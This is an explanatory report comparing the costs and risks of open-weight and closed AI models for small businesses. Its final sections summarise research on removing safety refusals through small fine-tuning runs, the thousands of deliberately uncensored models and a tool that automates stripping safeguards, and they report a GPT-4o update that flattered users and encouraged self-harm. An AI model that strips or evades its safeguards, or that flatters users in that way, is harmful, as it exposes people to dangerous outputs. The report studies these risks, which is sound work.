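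Nagle and Yue also asked how often buyers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an open one. They combined OpenRouter's usage figures with scores from four sets of tests, including GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. For each closed model in use each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher and cost less. When they found one, they recalculated the bill as if it had handled all the closed model's traffic.

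GPT-4.1 was one of the closed models that lost their traffic in this exercise. It was used far more than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, although Qwen scored higher on GPQA (0.75 against 0.67) and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

Several open models often qualified as replacements, so Nagle and Yue tried three rules for choosing among them. Total spending fell by 57.4% when they picked the highest-scoring model, 70.6% when they picked the one with the best ratio of performance to price, and 80.0% when they picked the cheapest. The average test score rose by about 14%, because every replacement was better than the model it replaced.

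OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and the headline figure comes from scaling up:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

The $35.1 billion is an estimate of what customers worldwide spent on model APIs in 2025. Nagle and Yue extended it from a half-year figure by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that had surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies and is an investor in OpenRouter. With other estimates of the market's size and the other two savings rates, the calculated savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

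The calculation assumes that buyers care only about price and test scores, which Nagle and Yue acknowledge is incomplete. A closed model may invent fewer facts, write in a better style or come with a supplier that accepts legal responsibility, and none of this would show up in their data. A firm may also have spent months adapting its prompts to one model. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, notes that the estimate excludes switching costs, which vary greatly between users. The study therefore cannot separate the part of the $24.8 billion that bought things buyers wanted from the part wasted by buyers who had not noticed that a better model existed.

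Part of the saving does not require an open model. Many of the closed models that lost their traffic in the exercise were old, and Nagle and Yue note that their users could have switched to newer, cheaper closed models instead. They also ran the calculation in reverse and found that users of open models would pay $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the market if they had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This range is a better guide to what open models were already saving their users in 2025, and it is at most a twentieth of the headline figure.

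The data leave out chatbot subscriptions, models that firms run on their own machines, and fine-tuned models. The last omission matters most for small businesses, because a small tuned model can match a much larger one on a narrow task. Nagle and Yue argue that their sample makes the estimate conservative, since OpenRouter users are unusually willing to try different models and still mostly chose closed ones. That is reasonable for the share of use, but the estimate still leaves out the costs of switching. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. The method is published, so readers can check how much each assumption contributes to the estimate.

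### What buyers have done since

Buyers have since moved much of their text to open models. On OpenRouter, closed models handled about 80% of tokens in the summer of 2025. In the week of 9 November 2026, open-weight models handled 73%, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the open-weight share on Vercel's gateway rose from less than 10% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. It passed 70% in the index Vercel published in October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

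Spending has shifted to open models much less than usage has. Open models accounted for 14% of estimated spending on Vercel's gateway in August, from which Vaughan-Nichols calculates that closed tokens cost 7.8 times as much as open ones. On OpenRouter, closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending, which implies a similar price ratio. Vercel's spending figures value every request at the model developer's list price, so they leave out discounts from other hosts. Its open-weight category includes only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI.

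Open models can handle most of the tokens on a platform even if most businesses there don't use them. Most of the growth on OpenRouter came from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task and send it the same files and instructions each time. In November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests. A few heavy users can therefore determine which kind of model handles the most tokens. In June, open models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in a live product, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

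The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 to $0.14 per million between January and November 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's study, attributes 28% of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and another 33% to caching, a discount for text that the host has recently processed and kept in memory. The average price on Vercel's gateway also fell, by 23.2% in August alone, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

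Some evidence on whether open models are good enough comes from buyers who kept paying for expensive closed ones. Anthropic collected 65% of all spending on Vercel's gateway in July 2026 for 30% of the tokens, at 4.4 times the average price of everyone else's, even though customers can change models there with one line of code. Inattention cannot explain all of this, because three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models that month, though some customers may not have compared the alternatives. Many seem to have concluded that cheap models could do some of their work and not the rest. A small firm has to judge for each task whether a cheap model is good enough.

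### A shop with 500 messages a day

Suppose a shop receives 500 customer messages a day and wants a model to draft the replies. Each message uses 2,000 tokens, counting the shop's instructions, the customer's text and the draft. Over a year that makes

500 × 365 × 2,000 = 365 million tokens.

At Nagle and Yue's average prices for 2025, the shop would pay about $680 for a closed model or $84 for an open one. The open model would save 88%, but that is less than $600.

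Output tokens currently cost several times as much as input tokens, so the two have to be counted separately. If 1,800 of the 2,000 tokens are input and 200 are output, the shop buys 328.5 million input tokens and 36.5 million output tokens a year. The table uses Amazon's own price for Ergo and OpenAI's official rates. The rates for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna come from OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers, so a small shop's terms may differ.

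| Model | Type | Price per million tokens, input / output | Shop's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2.00 / $10.00 | $1,022 |
| Ergo | Open | $1.00 / $3.00 | $438 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $0.20 / $1.20 | $110 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 / $0.50 | $51 |

The shop would save $584 a year by choosing Ergo over GPT-6.1 Sol, but it would save more with either version of Luna. A cheap open model would save it about as much as Luna. The shop's bill would be $1,086 at OpenAI's listed rates for GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Flash costs roughly 90% less, so the shop would pay around $110 for it. For simple messages, the shop therefore saves most by using a small model, and whether the weights are open makes little difference to the bill.

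These bills could be much higher or lower in practice. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for that text as output. Another 1,000 tokens of reasoning per message would add $1,825 a year with GPT-6.1 Sol, $548 with Ergo and $219 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Caching, however, can lower a bill. If 1,500 tokens of every message were the same standing instructions, and OpenAI charged its cached rate for them each time, the GPT-6.1 Sol bill would fall from $1,022 to about $500. Ergo's price advantage would then nearly disappear, unless its host gave a similar discount.

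Staff time costs more than any of this. If an hour of an employee's time costs the shop $30, the $584 a year saved by moving from GPT-6.1 Sol to Ergo covers about 19 hours. If choosing a host, reading the licence, rewriting prompts and checking answers takes 40 hours, the move costs $1,200 and takes two years to pay back, by which time prices and models will have changed. The shop would need just over 1,000 messages a day, about twice its actual number, to recover the cost within one year.

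The comparison is more favorable to open models if the shop is starting from nothing, because it has to write instructions, connect its mailbox and test the replies whichever model it chooses. Since both kinds usually accept the same format of request, trying both on the same 200 old messages may add only a few hours. The 40 hours are a disadvantage of the open model mainly when the shop already has a closed one that works.

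Small differences in quality can outweigh the saving. Suppose an employee needs three minutes, or $1.50 of working time, to repair a bad draft. Ergo's $584 saving disappears if it produces 389 more bad drafts a year than GPT-6.1 Sol, or about one extra in every 470 messages. A test on 200 messages could not detect a difference that small. At this volume, the shop should choose among models that cost a few hundred dollars a year mainly by the quality of their replies.

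By the same arithmetic, the best financial case for fine-tuning is that it could reduce the number of bad drafts. If training on the shop's own replies lowered the share of bad drafts by one percentage point, the shop would avoid 1,825 repairs a year, saving 91 hours of work worth about $2,700. Cheaper tokens alone wouldn't cover the cost of fine-tuning, because checking 1,000 training examples would take 33 hours and cost $1,000 in wages, more than most of the bills in the table. The tuned model would also have to run on shared hardware, since a dedicated machine would cost more than the shop saved.

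### When a dedicated machine pays

A rented graphics processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while an API charges only for use. Gibson and Elmalaha found that below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cost Airbnb less than a dedicated processor. The shop's 500 messages a day average 0.35 a minute, so its traffic would have to grow 43 to 86 times to reach that range. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, a suitable processor would cost $8,760 a year.

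The shop's break-even point would differ from Airbnb's. Airbnb's model returns only a score for each text, while the shop's has to write a reply, so one processor would handle fewer of the shop's messages. The shop's messages are also probably longer, which makes each API call more expensive and lowers the break-even point. But even if the threshold were a tenth of Airbnb's, at 1.5 to 3 requests a minute, the shop would still receive far too few messages to reach it.

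The comparison also uses two expensive closed models. At thousands of requests a minute, the large closed models cost about a hundred times as much as renting the processor, and the cheapest closed options cost nearly five times as much. Costs for closed models rise in proportion to traffic, so the break-even point against the cheap ones must be about twenty times higher, between 300 and 600 requests a minute. That is five to ten requests a second, and few small firms receive even one customer message a second. Gibson and Elmalaha count only the rent of the processor, not the pay of the engineers who keep the system running.

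Whether a firm gains depends on more than its traffic. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) quotes Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, who says open models become a "no-brainer" to consider once a company has decent traffic, data from its users and a need to watch its margins. His institute develops open models, but his conditions match Airbnb's experience. A small firm could meet them if AI is central to its product. For example, a ten-person start-up that sells automatic invoice checking may process more text than a large manufacturer.

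### The ways a small firm can buy

A chatbot subscription needs no setup, so it is a natural starting point for a firm with little work for it to do. At an assumed $20 a month, it costs $240 a year per person. It does not suit a firm with 500 messages a day, because somebody has to paste in each message and copy out the answer. At half a minute each, that would take more than four hours a day. Twenty messages a day would take ten minutes, so automating the work through an API would not save enough to cover a programmer's fee.

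With an API, the shop doesn't have to copy text by hand, and it can choose between a closed model and a hosted open one. It makes sense to try the cheapest models of both kinds first and move to more expensive ones only if the replies are not good enough.

Running a model on a computer the shop already owns avoids token charges but still uses electricity. If the computer draws an average of 100 watts all year, it uses 876 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $175, more than the shop would pay for either version of Luna. At this volume, a firm needs a reason other than saving money to run a model on its own hardware, such as keeping customers' messages on the premises. The model also has to be small enough for the machine, and somebody has to restart it when it fails, even on a weekend.

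Many small firms will instead get an open model as part of software they already pay for, without choosing the model themselves. The software supplier can combine the traffic of many customers. Together, 43 to 86 shops like this one would reach Airbnb's break-even point against the large closed models, but it would take roughly 900 to 1,700 to break even against the cheap ones. The supplier can also spread 40 hours of testing across all the shops, which works out to minutes for each.

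Software companies had begun to look into open models by August 2026, but most had not gone far. Fitz Nowlan, an executive at the software company SmartBear, told Kulp that his firm was testing where open models made financial sense and might send some prompts to them. Rajeev Singh, who runs Smartsheet, said most software vendors were probably considering them as protection against volatile prices from the leading developers, but his company still mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon. Harman Kaur of the security company Tanium said open models were expensive at first because of the decisions needed about models, hosting and uses, and she was unsure whether to offer customers a Chinese one. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC had not yet seen clients adopt open models on a large scale.

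If a supplier does cut its costs this way, it may keep the savings as profit. Competition should lead suppliers to pass some of the savings on to customers, but none of the studies of token prices measures whether they do. For small businesses this is the largest gap in the evidence, because suppliers can turn cheap tokens into real savings more easily than anyone else.

### What surveys show about small firms

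The most direct claim about small firms comes from *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a Linux Foundation Research study commissioned by Meta, which develops open models. According to Meta's summary, smaller businesses use open-source AI at a higher rate than larger ones. Two-thirds of the organisations surveyed believed it was cheaper to deploy than proprietary AI, and nearly half of those gave cost as a reason for choosing it.

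These answers record what organisations believe about costs rather than what they spend. According to the summary, companies would also have to spend 3.5 times as much if open-source software did not exist. That figure covers software in general, which firms have used for decades, so it is weak evidence of whether an open-weight language model would lower a shop's bills. Meta benefits if readers apply the figure to language models anyway. The finding about smaller businesses may still be right, since a firm with a small budget has more reason to look for a free model.

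Small firms in the EU use AI of any kind much less than large ones do. In 2024, about 11% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used it, compared with 21% of those with 50 to 249 and 41% of larger ones, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Use has grown since then, and the survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which would include many shops. Even if small firms that use AI favour open models, only a small minority of the small firms surveyed could have been using them in 2024.

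Training is cheap enough that a small firm could afford to fine-tune a model, but none of these sources measures how many do. Nagle and Yue excluded tuned models, Vercel sorts its traffic by model rather than by customer size, and Eurostat's percentages cover every kind of AI.

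## Data control, choice of supplier and new products

For a shop with 500 messages a day, the choice between an open and a closed model changes the yearly bill by less than $1,000. Data control and choice of supplier may matter more, since a small firm may hold records that it must not send to anyone, or rely on a supplier that could withdraw the model. Open models may also help firms that never choose one, by pushing down prices and letting other people build products on them.

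### Keeping records on the premises

A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machine does not have to send its text to a supplier. A clinic could summarise patient notes, or an accountant could sort clients' bank statements, on a computer with no internet connection.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) says one reason to encourage open models is that many businesses have sensitive data they cannot send to closed vendors. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya writes that in its own practice and its industry, closed models are often better for drafting and general analysis. It says open models matter for legally privileged material that cannot leave the premises, and for work that a regulator or court may later want to audit. Kulp also found open models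 more popular in highly regulated industries, though far from the norm in business generally.

Privacy laws commonly let a firm send data to an outside supplier under a suitable contract. In the United States, for example, a clinic may share patient records with a supplier that signs an agreement to protect them. Large developers of closed models offer business customers such contracts, which can forbid training on the customer's data and limit how long the supplier keeps it. A firm that stores its email and files with a cloud company has already accepted much the same arrangement.

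A contract with a supplier cannot prevent a leak, but it lets the firm hold the supplier responsible. With a local model, the firm relies on its own security, and an office computer with a weak password may be easier to break into than a large supplier's data centre. The firm must also use a smaller model unless it can afford several data-centre processors. Running a model locally therefore makes most sense when a client or a rule forbids outside processing, the task is narrow enough for a small model, and somebody can keep the machine secure.

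A business that uses an open model through a hosting company sends its data off the premises. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They found that companies hosting the same model differ in nationality and in their policies on customers' data. OpenRouter can switch a customer's requests between hosts according to price and speed, so a clinic that uses it would have to limit its requests to hosts whose terms it has checked. The clinic does gain a wider choice of hosts, perhaps including one in its own country. Using a Chinese model through an American host does not in itself send any data to China.

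### A model the supplier cannot withdraw

In June 2026, the US government temporarily limited non-US persons' access to Anthropic's newest AI system after the company's partners reported ways around the safeguards, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The restriction showed the value of a model that nobody can withdraw, since a foreign firm running its own open model could have kept using it. The following month, PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that restrictions on advanced US models were increasing companies' interest in open ones.

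Suppliers can also make less visible changes. Mishcon de Reya warns that a closed developer can reduce a model's abilities at any time without notice. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) discusses suppliers that also compete with their customers. Such a supplier could answer a rival's requests more slowly or give them lower priority, and explain this as a shortage of capacity or a safety measure. Outsiders cannot easily see how a supplier ranks requests, so it is hard to tell whether any supplier does this. Competition from a supplier is a realistic concern for software companies, though not for a business such as a hairdresser. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear told Kulp that one attraction of open models was avoiding the chance that an AI lab would launch a competing product.

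Local models keep working when an internet connection or a cloud service fails (Brookings, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, 2026). That would help a rural clinic with a poor connection, as long as its own computer is reliable.

In return, the firm takes on the maintenance. The weights do not change, but someone has to install security updates for the software that runs them. Two hours of this work a month at $30 an hour would cost $720 a year, more than the $584 the shop would save by moving from GPT-6.1 Sol to Ergo. The model also falls behind newer ones. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. An old model may still sort invoices well, but a firm that wants better drafts every year will have to replace it.

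Using a hosted open model avoids most of this work, but the customer is independent of its host only if it can find another. In the 30 days to 6 December 2025, 137 open models on OpenRouter had one host, 32 had two, and 14 had at least ten. A customer using a less popular model may therefore have only one seller. It could still download the weights and run the model on a rented processor, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

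A firm cannot make a developer publish the next version of a model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI, which means many users depend on a few companies in one country for improvements. They also depend on one website, Hugging Face, for downloads. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA bought Hugging Face in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion. Depending on these companies for updates and downloads does not affect the copies that firms already have.

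Most firms make little use of their freedom to switch. According to Demirer and colleagues, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model. Being able to switch can still help them, because a supplier has a reason to treat customers well when they can easily leave.

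### Competition among hosts

The number of companies selling access to models through OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because new companies joined to host open models. More than 20 companies hosted some of the most popular models.

This competition helps to explain why open models' prices change so often. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, the chance of a host changing its price for an open model in a given week was 10.5%, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Open models' prices tended to fall gradually, while most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale.

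Despite competition, hosts charge different prices for the same open model. Demirer and colleagues measured the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the hosts' prices divided by their average). It was close to zero for most closed models, whose developers usually fix the price by contract, and as high as 1.7 for some open ones. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but the researchers still found the spread surprisingly large. Hosts can also store the weights at lower precision or accept shorter inputs, so two hosts may sell slightly different versions under the same name. A small firm can save money by comparing hosts, but it should test the one it chooses.

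### Whether closed prices follow

The option of switching to a good open model could limit what closed developers charge, even if few customers switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this argument and gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. The paper also cites industry reports that DeepSeek has been the reference point for API prices in China since early 2025, including for customers who never used it.

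*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) goes further and asserts that every major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors. The paper does not test this directly. Its price history has 62 records from 2020 to 2026, and its main evidence is that prices began to fall faster in May 2024. DeepSeek-V2 came out around then at $0.14 per million input tokens. But OpenAI also launched GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and soon afterwards GPT-4o-mini at $0.15. These cheaper closed models could explain the change just as well as DeepSeek-V2. Du also tried many dates and picked the one with the sharpest break, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

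Du's other example concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In the third quarter of 2024, the recorded price of a reasoning model was 83 times that of an ordinary one. By the first quarter of 2025, it was about half the ordinary price. Du treats this as evidence that new competitors can bring high prices down, but the 2025 figure is the price of DeepSeek-R1 itself, $0.55. In the next quarter, the recorded model was OpenAI's o3 at $10, and the ratio rose to 23. R1 was a cheap open alternative, but closed reasoning models remained expensive. OpenAI did charge a third less for o3 than the $15 it had charged for o1, and R1 may have contributed to that.

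Du found almost no steady decline in the prices of the most expensive models, with time explaining only 3% of the variation. Demirer and colleagues similarly found that new closed models often cost about the same as the ones they replaced, as when Claude Sonnet 4 followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Open models may still be putting pressure on closed developers, because a developer can respond by offering a better model at the old price.

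There is some evidence that buyers treat open and closed models as substitutes. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that their shares of one marketplace moved with their relative prices and abilities. However, *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand. It concluded that developers of closed models could still charge high prices for work customers considered critical.

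OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna three days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. The release may have prompted the cut, but K3 was expensive and Luna was cheap, so they were not close rivals. To show that open releases lower the prices of closed models, researchers would need to compare prices before and after a release, both for closed models that the new model could replace and for those it could not. None of these studies does so. The existing evidence makes it plausible that open models push down the prices of cheap closed models, which are the ones most small firms would buy. The evidence is much weaker for the most capable models.

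### Models and products built by others

Somebody else may already have adapted an open model to a small firm's needs. For example, a company that sells booking software to Welsh-speaking dentists could fine-tune an open model on its own examples, whereas OpenAI has little reason to train a model for so few customers. Other derivative models suit particular hardware. NVIDIA published a compressed version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that runs faster but may be less precise. Brookings reports that Hugging Face used this version to investigate a break-in after closed models had refused some of the work.

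*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, each starting from a base model, and Gillin puts the total at more than 3 million by November 2026. These totals are a poor guide to how many models are useful. By December 2025, OpenRouter had listed only 434 open models that customers could use through an API, but models not listed there can still be valuable to people who run them themselves.

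Downloads are a better guide to demand, although one user may download the same model many times. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of Hugging Face downloads were of models at least two modifications away from the original, so some people do build on each other's changes.

Poor documentation makes many derivative models risky for a business. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important piece of information missing or wrong. It also cites a study of 159,000 models in which only 32% had a stated licence and 14% had disclosed training data. Without a stated licence, a firm cannot be sure that it may use a model commercially.

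Start-ups can also build products around a model without changing it, by writing a "harness", the software that adapts a model to a particular job, as Claude Code does for programming. Brookings argues that open weights let anyone do this, but outsiders can write harnesses for closed models too, and independent coding tools such as Cursor already send requests to models through APIs. A product maker needs open weights to alter the model itself or run it on a device. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which cannot wait even a few tens of milliseconds for a distant computer to reply.

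Some suppliers to other businesses favour open models for routine work. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of Anything, whose customers build apps with AI, told Gillin that most of the work agents do is not hard and that companies overpay for frontier models. Dheeraj Pandey, who runs DevRev, a customer-support software company, said open models were almost as accurate on business tasks. DevRev designed the benchmark it uses to compare them. These are executives' accounts rather than independent measurements.

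### Start-ups and ordinary small businesses

A venture-funded AI start-up and a bakery are both small businesses, but they need different things from a model. The start-up may want to modify the weights and avoid depending on a supplier that could become a competitor, and it may process enough text to keep a rented processor fully used. The bakery wants software that works and probably will not know which model the software uses.

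Technology companies and their investors have done much of the lobbying for open weights. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and the start-up investor Y Combinator were among the 32 signatories of a July 2026 joint statement supporting open-weight models (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). In December, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, told lawmakers that firms in every sector benefit from these models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

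The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that small-business owners who visited Congress in October described how AI was raising productivity and creating jobs, and why it must stay accessible. Their request was about AI in general, so a cheap closed model can meet it as well as an open one can.

The usage data also come mostly from technology firms. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as disproportionately young and start-up-oriented, and programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens. Their results show that hosts compete for customers like these, while a bakery can gain only through its software supplier.

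### What the AI Action Plan promised small firms

The July 2025 plan included one promise about open models specifically for small and medium-sized businesses. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was to "convene stakeholders" to help such businesses adopt them. The plan set no deadline, budget or target.

The plan also proposed a better market for computing power. It says that companies that need a lot of computing power must often sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, and many start-ups cannot afford these contracts. In a spot market they could buy processor time as they needed it, and in a forward market they could fix a price in advance. This would mainly help start-ups that train large models, because a shop that fine-tunes a small one may need only a few dollars' worth of processor time.

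By 27 August 2026, the government had created neither market, according to the Wilson Center's audit. NVIDIA and six financial institutions had announced plans for private financing of computing power, but had not signed final agreements. The government had made more progress with the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers computing power and other tools. The programme had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but it does not serve ordinary businesses.

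The Wilson Center reports no NTIA meeting on small firms' use of open models, though officials may have met businesses privately. *One Year Later*, a review by the trade publication GovCIO of the main programmes launched under the plan, lists no programme aimed at small firms or open models. Of the plan's 103 recommendations, the Wilson Center counted seven as completed, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public records.

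The White House's national security technology strategy of August 2026 also makes no mention of open weights in its 24 pages, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). The strategy lists 12 subfields of AI and autonomy but says its lists are not comprehensive, and the White House science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

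## What a developer can no longer control after release

A firm that downloads a model no longer depends on the developer, but the developer loses most of its means of preventing misuse. The developer of a closed model usually trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters what users send and receive, monitors accounts, suspends people who break the rules, and corrects faults for every customer at once. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so they are included in every copy, and anyone who has a copy can alter them.

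### Which safeguards survive publication

A published model starts with the same trained refusals as the developer's own copy. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which drew on 8,608 model repositories, found that unmodified open models still complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or criminal instructions, and that modified models complied substantially more often.

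A developer can publish filters along with a model's weights. Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools very valuable but point out that anyone running the model can easily disable them. An honest firm has no reason to disable them and can use them to protect its customers.

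A developer can monitor how people use its model only if their requests pass through its computers. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are and notice when one keeps asking for malware. An open model can run on a computer with no internet connection, so its developer cannot see what people ask it (NPR, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Michigan Public, 2026).

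The developer of an open-weight model cannot suspend users who have no account with it. Hosting companies can filter, monitor and suspend their own customers, much as a closed developer would. Most small firms that want a large open model will use a host, so hosts can still supervise much of the ordinary use. But the developer does not control how strict each host is, and a customer suspended by one host can go to another or rent a machine to run the model.

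The developer also loses the ability to fix the model for all users at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released later that year, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

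Labels on AI-generated content are also hard to enforce. Tse and colleagues note that a company selling access to a model through an API can add watermarks or other marks of origin to its output. Someone running an open model locally can leave them out, which makes fake images and text harder to trace.

### How cheaply people can remove refusals

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training that took developers a lot of work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3% before fine-tuning to 80% after. Fine-tuning on only ten examples raised it to 50%.

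Closed models are also vulnerable if customers can train them. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through an API, went from a harmful response rate of 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20. But the developer of a closed model can still screen the training data, monitor how customers use the result, and withdraw the service.

The problem persists in newer models. Researchers led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and got past the safeguards of every one by modifying it, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

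The work has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to take a senior data scientist, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it. It can take only a few minutes. A cheap laptop can handle only small models, however, and fine-tuning and running the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to Tse and colleagues. This offers limited protection, because anyone who manages it can publish the altered version for everyone else, as happened with Ergo within a day of its release.

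10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 original models, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users made 8,164 compressed copies of such models. These copies are in separate accounts, so they remain available if Hugging Face deletes an original. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after someone released a tool in late 2025 that automates removing safeguards.

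Other counts differ because researchers use different definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads. But the list includes Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model with 20 million downloads, so the average is a poor measure of demand for deliberately altered models.

The number of altered models does not measure how much harm they do. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and for writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The legitimate uses NPR reported include security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

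### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

A firm can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In the same 2023 study, Qi and colleagues trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the share of harmful instructions for which the model's response received the worst grade rose in every case.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
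|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 31.8% of the time after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset alone, and 21.8% of the time when 250 refusals were mixed in. With 1,000 refusals, the rate was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

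Those models are long out of date, but later work found the same effect in newer ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 harmless examples from one collection or the other. They used LoRA with 4-bit weights, a cheap fine-tuning method that suits a small firm. Every fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of the 440 unsafe instructions they tested than it had before fine-tuning.

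Training Llama on answers it had written itself, instead of human-written ones, did much less damage. This suggests that the problem comes from new content or style in the examples and not from the mechanics of fine-tuning. If so, a firm has more reason to worry when its replies differ greatly from the model's own.

Screening training data for harmful examples does not prevent further training from accidentally weakening a model's safety, because harmless examples can also do this. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research in which only 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.

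The size of the effect varies widely. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared publicly available models with the safety-trained versions from the same families. Eight models in the Llama 3.2 1B family scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety, with results ranging from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2. Four Qwen models showed no loss on average. The largest Llama loss was for the base model, which had not had the safety training. Excluding that model, the average Llama loss is 3.1 points. The sample also includes deliberately unsafe versions, so it cannot show how much damage an ordinary firm should expect.

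### What to test in a customer chatbot

The risk depends on who can send text to the model. Mastercard's model reads card statements and fills in ten fields, which leaves little room for a dangerous answer. But customers can type anything into a chatbot. The shop with 500 messages a day, for example, might fine-tune a model on its old replies and let it answer customers without an employee checking the drafts.

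The shop could test the same four things that Han and Takahashi's audit measured: whether the model helps with harmful requests, helps with cyberattacks, refuses harmless requests, and has lost general ability. The harmful test requests might include a customer asking how to hurt himself or asking for another customer's address. The harmless ones should include some that sound alarming, such as how to kill a wasps' nest. General ability also needs attention because the eight Llama models lost an average of 9.5 points in it, more than they lost in safety.

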